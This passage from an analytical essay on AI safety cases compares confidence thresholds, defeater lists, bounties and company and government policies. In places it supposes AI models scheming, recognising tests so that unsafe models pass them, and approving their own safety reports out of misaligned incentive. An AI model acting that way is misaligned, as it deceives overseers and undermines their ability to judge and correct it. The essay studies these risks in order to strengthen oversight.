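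The paper gives smaller examples of the same drift. In the template that the 2025 project used, the claim about new kinds of cyber attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. The seven-day argument was an attempt to supply one. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a proposal to review safety cases alongside "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous. They point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a weaker objection to the counter-cases in the Google DeepMind review, which were a way for reviewers to find faults, not documents that a regulator would require.

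Their central argument is that the record of nuclear power and aviation, which supporters of AI safety cases often cite, is no evidence that safety cases will work for AI if developers adopt the name and the diagrams but leave out the methods. This is right, but it leaves open whether the omitted methods would work for AI. An engineer can design a valve to fail closed, but nobody has a comparably dependable way to train a model not to scheme, and a record of careful training decisions might give little assurance about the resulting model.

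Such a record could still improve both kinds of confidence. A developer with no evidence about how its training process affects scheming has little basis for choosing a prior. A list of defeaters that starts with the finished model will omit doubts about earlier choices, such as whether developers trained on material that taught the model how its overseers work. Developers can easily remove that material before training, but may find the knowledge hard to remove afterwards.

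### What the numbers and the defeaters changed

In these projects, specific doubts led to specific changes without anyone needing a probability. The CrowdStrike example gave Google DeepMind a reason to weaken or restrict its claim about human oversight. The open defeaters were one reason RobotCorp could not reuse the company's case, and they turned a decision about deployment into one about investment. A figure of 22% would have given a decision-maker reason not to rely on the seven-day claim, but the doubt that "attackers try to stay hidden" also shows engineers what to work on.

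The numbers were most useful when they required no estimates about a model. The 99.3% is calculated from a target and the number of parts in the argument, and adding three fractions shows that the allowance was exceeded. Both calculations check whether a case could support its top claim even if all the evidence turned out well. A list of defeaters can't provide this check because it contains no target to compare with.

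Neither approach produced an estimate of how dangerous a real model was. The 2025 project calculated a probability from invented inputs. The 2026 review examined real tests of a real model but gave only ratings of "weak" and "moderate", which would not let an executive distinguish a risk of 1 in 20 from one of 1 in 20,000. Practitioners may not mind the lack of a number. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

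The review team could have learned more with little extra work. Its six members read the case separately before they discussed it. Each could have recorded a probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities in question, both then and again three months later. If the six figures had started far apart and converged, the reviewers would have reached something like a shared estimate by searching for defeaters. If the figures had stayed between, say, 40% and 99%, an executive would have known that six informed people could study the same evidence for three months and still disagree about whether it was enough.

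## When a safety case is good enough to act on

An executive or regulator who reads a safety case has to decide whether to approve the system or hold it back. Whether the case expresses confidence as a percentage or as a list of remaining doubts, they need a rule for when the percentage is high enough or the doubts are small enough. Engineers who build cars or aircraft can look up in a standard how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier AI had no such standard, so developers had to decide for themselves how much was enough.

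### A threshold for confidence

Suppose deploying a system brings a benefit B if its top claim is true and a harm H if the claim is false, while holding it back brings neither. For an assessor with confidence p in the claim, the average result of deploying is

pB − (1 − p)H,

which is positive when

p > H ÷ (H + B).

The probabilistic rule is to deploy a system when confidence that it is safe exceeds H / (H + B), where H is the harm from deploying it if it is unsafe and B is the benefit if it is safe. If the harm would be 10,000 times the benefit, the threshold is about 99.99%. Legal theorists derive the probability needed for a conviction in the same way.

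In terms of odds, the rule is to deploy if the odds that the claim is true are greater than H ÷ B. In the earlier example, testing could not raise the odds above 45 to 1, so it could justify deployment only if the harm were less than 45 times the benefit. To reach odds of 10,000 to 1 from the same 90% prior, the assessor would need tests that fewer than about 1 in 1,100 unsafe models could pass.

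H is the average harm if the claim is false, not the worst possible harm. If a false claim led to the worst outcome only one time in 100 and otherwise did no damage, a ratio of 10,000 would fall to 100, and the threshold would fall from 99.99% to about 99%.

The developer can best supply evidence for p, but it should not choose H and B. Suppose a release would bring the company a benefit of $1 billion, and would cost the public $10 billion if the model were unsafe. If courts would make the company pay only $1 billion of that, its own threshold would be 50%, compared with about 91% when everyone's losses are counted.

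Passing the threshold does not make deployment the best choice either, because the developer can also wait. Suppose the harm would be 100 times the benefit and confidence is 99.5%, just above the threshold of 99.0%. Deploying now is worth 0.995 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.495, counting the full benefit as 1. A further test would catch half of all unsafe models and reject no safe ones, but the delay would cost 5% of the benefit. Testing first is worth

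0.995 × 0.95 − 0.0025 × 100 ≈ 0.695,

so the developer should test first. Companies do sometimes wait. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

Even if nobody has examined the system, the rule still gives an answer, based entirely on the prior. A company whose last ten models caused no disaster could apply the (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) rule, get a confidence of 11 ÷ 12, and release an untested eleventh model whenever the harm would be less than 11 times the benefit. An assessor who used a worst-case prior and had no prior belief they could justify would start at zero confidence and refuse to release the model.

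### How a developer could pass without a safer system

The easiest way to meet a confidence threshold is to choose a convenient prior. If the tests can multiply the odds by at most 5 and the threshold is 10,000 to 1, a developer can claim to have started at just over 2,000 to 1, or 99.95%. Barrett and colleagues note that outsiders find it hard to trust estimates they cannot reproduce or whose reasoning they cannot see. Requiring worst-case priors leaves developers less room to choose a convenient one. A regulator could also set the prior itself, or make the developer record one before the tests begin.

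Another remedy is to check the assessor's record. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster who is wrong one time in 20, so the 95% refers to the forecaster's reliability, not the chance of particular weather. Nobody has a record like that for catastrophes, but assessors could make forecasts that can be checked within months, such as whether the next model will pass a particular test. If an assessor's "95%" forecasts came true 70% of the time, a regulator would have good reason to ignore that assessor's claim of 99.99% confidence.

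A developer can also redivide the claims. Imagine a system with 20 separate hazards, each of which would do 50 times as much harm as the system does good. If the developer writes a separate claim for each hazard and compares its harm with the whole benefit, the threshold for each claim is 50 ÷ 51, or about 98.0%. Confidence of 98.1% in every claim is then enough. But the average harm is

20 × 0.019 × 50 = 19

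times the benefit, so deploying would be a terrible decision. The trick is to count the same benefit 20 times. The remedy is to set one limit for the top claim and divide it among the hazards, as the RobotCorp team did with its 1 in 10,000, and then to check that the parts add up.

Weakening the claim is harder to object to because it is often the honest thing to do. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer may be able to justify higher confidence in a more modest claim, and the Sizewell B regulators accepted one. But suppose a regulator asks only for 98% confidence in whatever the developer chooses to claim. A developer that is 95% sure that the chance of serious harm is below 1% would fail, but it could pass by claiming with 99% confidence that the chance is below 20%. The bound x + y − xy limits the chance of harm to about 6% in the rejected case and about 21% in the accepted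 one. The regulator therefore has to fix the claim before setting the threshold, and count the harm that could occur even if the claim is true.

### No serious doubt left open

The defeater rule is to deploy when no doubt above a stated level of risk remains open. Assurance 2.0 uses a version that doesn't allow "significant" doubts in a finished case. The developer has to list the doubts and answer each one, and somebody has to grade the risk of each doubt and decide whether the answer is good enough.

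This rule fails when nobody has looked for doubts, since an empty list contains no serious ones. A developer that searched for an afternoon would pass more easily than one that searched for a year. The regulator can prevent this by counting an inadequate search as a serious doubt, much as eliminative argumentation does. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a separate claim that its "threat modeling is sufficient", which at least gives critics something specific to dispute.

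The most direct way for a developer to cheat is to leave out a serious doubt, but they could also split it into several minor ones. If the limit for each doubt is a risk of 1 in 1,000, a single doubt with a risk of 4 in 1,000 blocks deployment, but five narrower doubts at 0.8 in 1,000 each do not. Assurance 2.0 prevents this by also limiting the total risk of minor doubts.

Under a rule about serious doubts, a developer gains nothing directly by listing trivial ones, but they still raise the defeater count and take up the reviewer's time. A reviewer with 160 working hours can spend eight hours on each of 20 doubts, but only ten minutes on each of 960. Gohar and colleagues want developers to record how severe each doubt is, partly to prevent this sort of gaming. They would also keep the objections that developers rejected, because an auditor can learn as much from those as from the accepted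 ones.

With records like these, the auditor can start with the most serious doubts and read how the developer dismissed them. But the developer may have graded the doubts itself, so the auditor should also check a random sample of the minor ones. If the developer graded 200 doubts as minor and was wrong about ten of them, a random sample of 40 has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten.

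### Paying outsiders to find doubts

A safety case's record of doubts may be incomplete. Barrett and colleagues argue that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, and recommend bringing in outside "safety-case red-teamers" whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the reasoning. A firm that earns a fixed fee and hopes for another contract has little reason to find many flaws. Paying outsiders for each serious doubt they raise gives them a reason to keep looking.

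Anthropic already pays people to raise one narrow kind of doubt about its safeguards, through a bug bounty for anyone who finds a worrying "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of bounty hunters combined. The company built an automated system, compared its findings with those from bounties on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September, and marked the goal as complete in October. Without the bounty hunters, the company would not have had this benchmark for its own search, but it also chose the benchmark and made the comparison itself.

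A bounty for doubts about a whole safety case would be harder to run than one for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can be tested, while people can argue indefinitely about whether "the tests do not represent real use" is a serious doubt. Someone independent should decide, since the developer would have to pay for every doubt it conceded. The payment has to rise with severity, or the developer will receive hundreds of trivial doubts. An unclaimed reward is weak evidence that the case is sound if the reward is small or if outsiders cannot see the relevant records, such as training data that only employees can read.

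### The better of two accounts

Under a comparative rule, the decision-maker deploys the system if the developer's account of why it is safe is better than the best account of why it is unsafe. Someone other than the developer has to write the second account, and a third party has to judge between the two.

If nobody has looked for a rival account, the developer wins by default. A developer can get nearly the same result by commissioning a weak rival or by withholding the evidence a good one would need. To prevent this, the rival team should have its own funding and the same access to evidence as the developer's team. The judge must also weigh the safe account against all the unsafe accounts combined, as the earlier reactor example showed.

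More seriously, the rule ignores the stakes. An account three times as plausible as its rivals is accepted whether the system is a shoe shop's chatbot or a reactor's controller. The judge could demand a bigger margin when more is at stake, but if the margin is H ÷ B, this is the probabilistic rule again. Or the judge could insist that no plausible unsafe account remain, which is close to the defeater rule.

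Comparing rival accounts of the evidence is a good way to prepare for the decision, though a poor rule for making it. A perfect test record, for instance, fits both a safe model and an unsafe one that recognises tests. A team paid to argue that the model is unsafe would look for an experiment where the two accounts predict different results, such as rerunning the tests with test awareness suppressed. The developer's own team has less reason to think of such an experiment.

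### What Anthropic's policy asks for

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, sets no confidence threshold. It recommends that any frontier developer whose models reach certain capabilities make "a strong argument" that particular catastrophes will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic presents this as advice for the whole industry and says that it cannot commit to following it unilaterally. This is a retreat from the original 2023 policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised then to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

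Anthropic does promise a Risk Report every three to six months, with an assessment of the remaining risk from each threat, an overall assessment, and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. This explanation compares H with B in words. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. They also receive internal feedback on its weaknesses, so they should see many doubts, but the policy does not require them to hold back a model while any particular doubt is unresolved.

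When Anthropic introduced the reports in February 2026, it said that they would "quantify risk", but the August report grades its main claims in words rather than numbers. One of these claims, that unknown "severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, rests on four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately adversarial training and a review of the actual training process each make it "somewhat unlikely".

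Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" leaves 20% of the concern and "somewhat unlikely" leaves 40%. If the four are independent, the rule for diverse support leaves

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0064,

or about 0.6%, which most people would call very unlikely. If all four share the same blind spot, the remaining doubt could be as high as 20%. The verbal grades hide the assumption that matters most, although numbers would hide it too unless someone wrote out the calculation.

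The August report also contains a review by Claude, the company's own model. Its criticism could be useful, but its approval is much less informative because a misaligned model would also have an incentive to approve a report that called it safe.

Anthropic must get outside review of a report only when the report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. The rules for choosing reviewers are sensible: they may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish a commentary within 30 days that includes any disagreement with the report's key claims. This commentary is the closest the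 policy comes to a public list of doubts, but Anthropic doesn't have to get one for most reports.

The policy also deals with a way of shrinking H. A developer may argue that its own model adds little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Imagine ten companies, each about to release a model with an independent 20% chance of causing the same catastrophe. Given the other nine, each company adds only

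0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 2.7%

to the risk, and might release its model on that basis. Together they create a risk of 89%. If such reasoning plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and the trust. That slows one company down, but it does nothing about the other nine. Anthropic itself writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

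### What other companies and governments ask for

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 called for a safety case review before the external launch of any model that had reached one of its critical capability levels. The review had to show that the risks had been reduced to a manageable level, but the framework didn't specify how confident anyone should be of that. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal advisory group reviewed safeguards. It received a report on the ways severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards worked, the remaining risk and the limitations of the evidence.

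The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring both probabilistic and defeater-based confidence. Companies that sign it estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, though they may do so in words, and add a safety margin for uncertainty. When they justify a release, they have to describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These conditions are defeaters, though the code doesn't use that term. A company could still satisfy the wording by listing only a few unlikely conditions.

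Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that makes sure the company fixes any issues found.

| Document | A number? | A list of open doubts? |
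|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | No | No, but any required outside review covers disagreements |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | No | No |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | No | Partly: limitations and remaining risk |
| EU code, July 2025 | Optional, for the risk | Partly: conditions that would overturn the justification |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | No, but companies must fix the issues they identify |

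Under the accord, a company that identifies fewer issues has less to fix, so the accord relies heavily on the auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed in December to hire auditors by 31 December, but that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors could start work before they have a standard to audit against. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the government has announced no means of enforcing the accord.

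Trump told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. That is a reason to settle early what the auditors may see, what they may publish and who can dismiss them. Their other clients also matter. An audit firm whose only clients were the six signatories would fail the test that Anthropic sets for its own reviewers, because all its income would come from the companies it was supposed to question.
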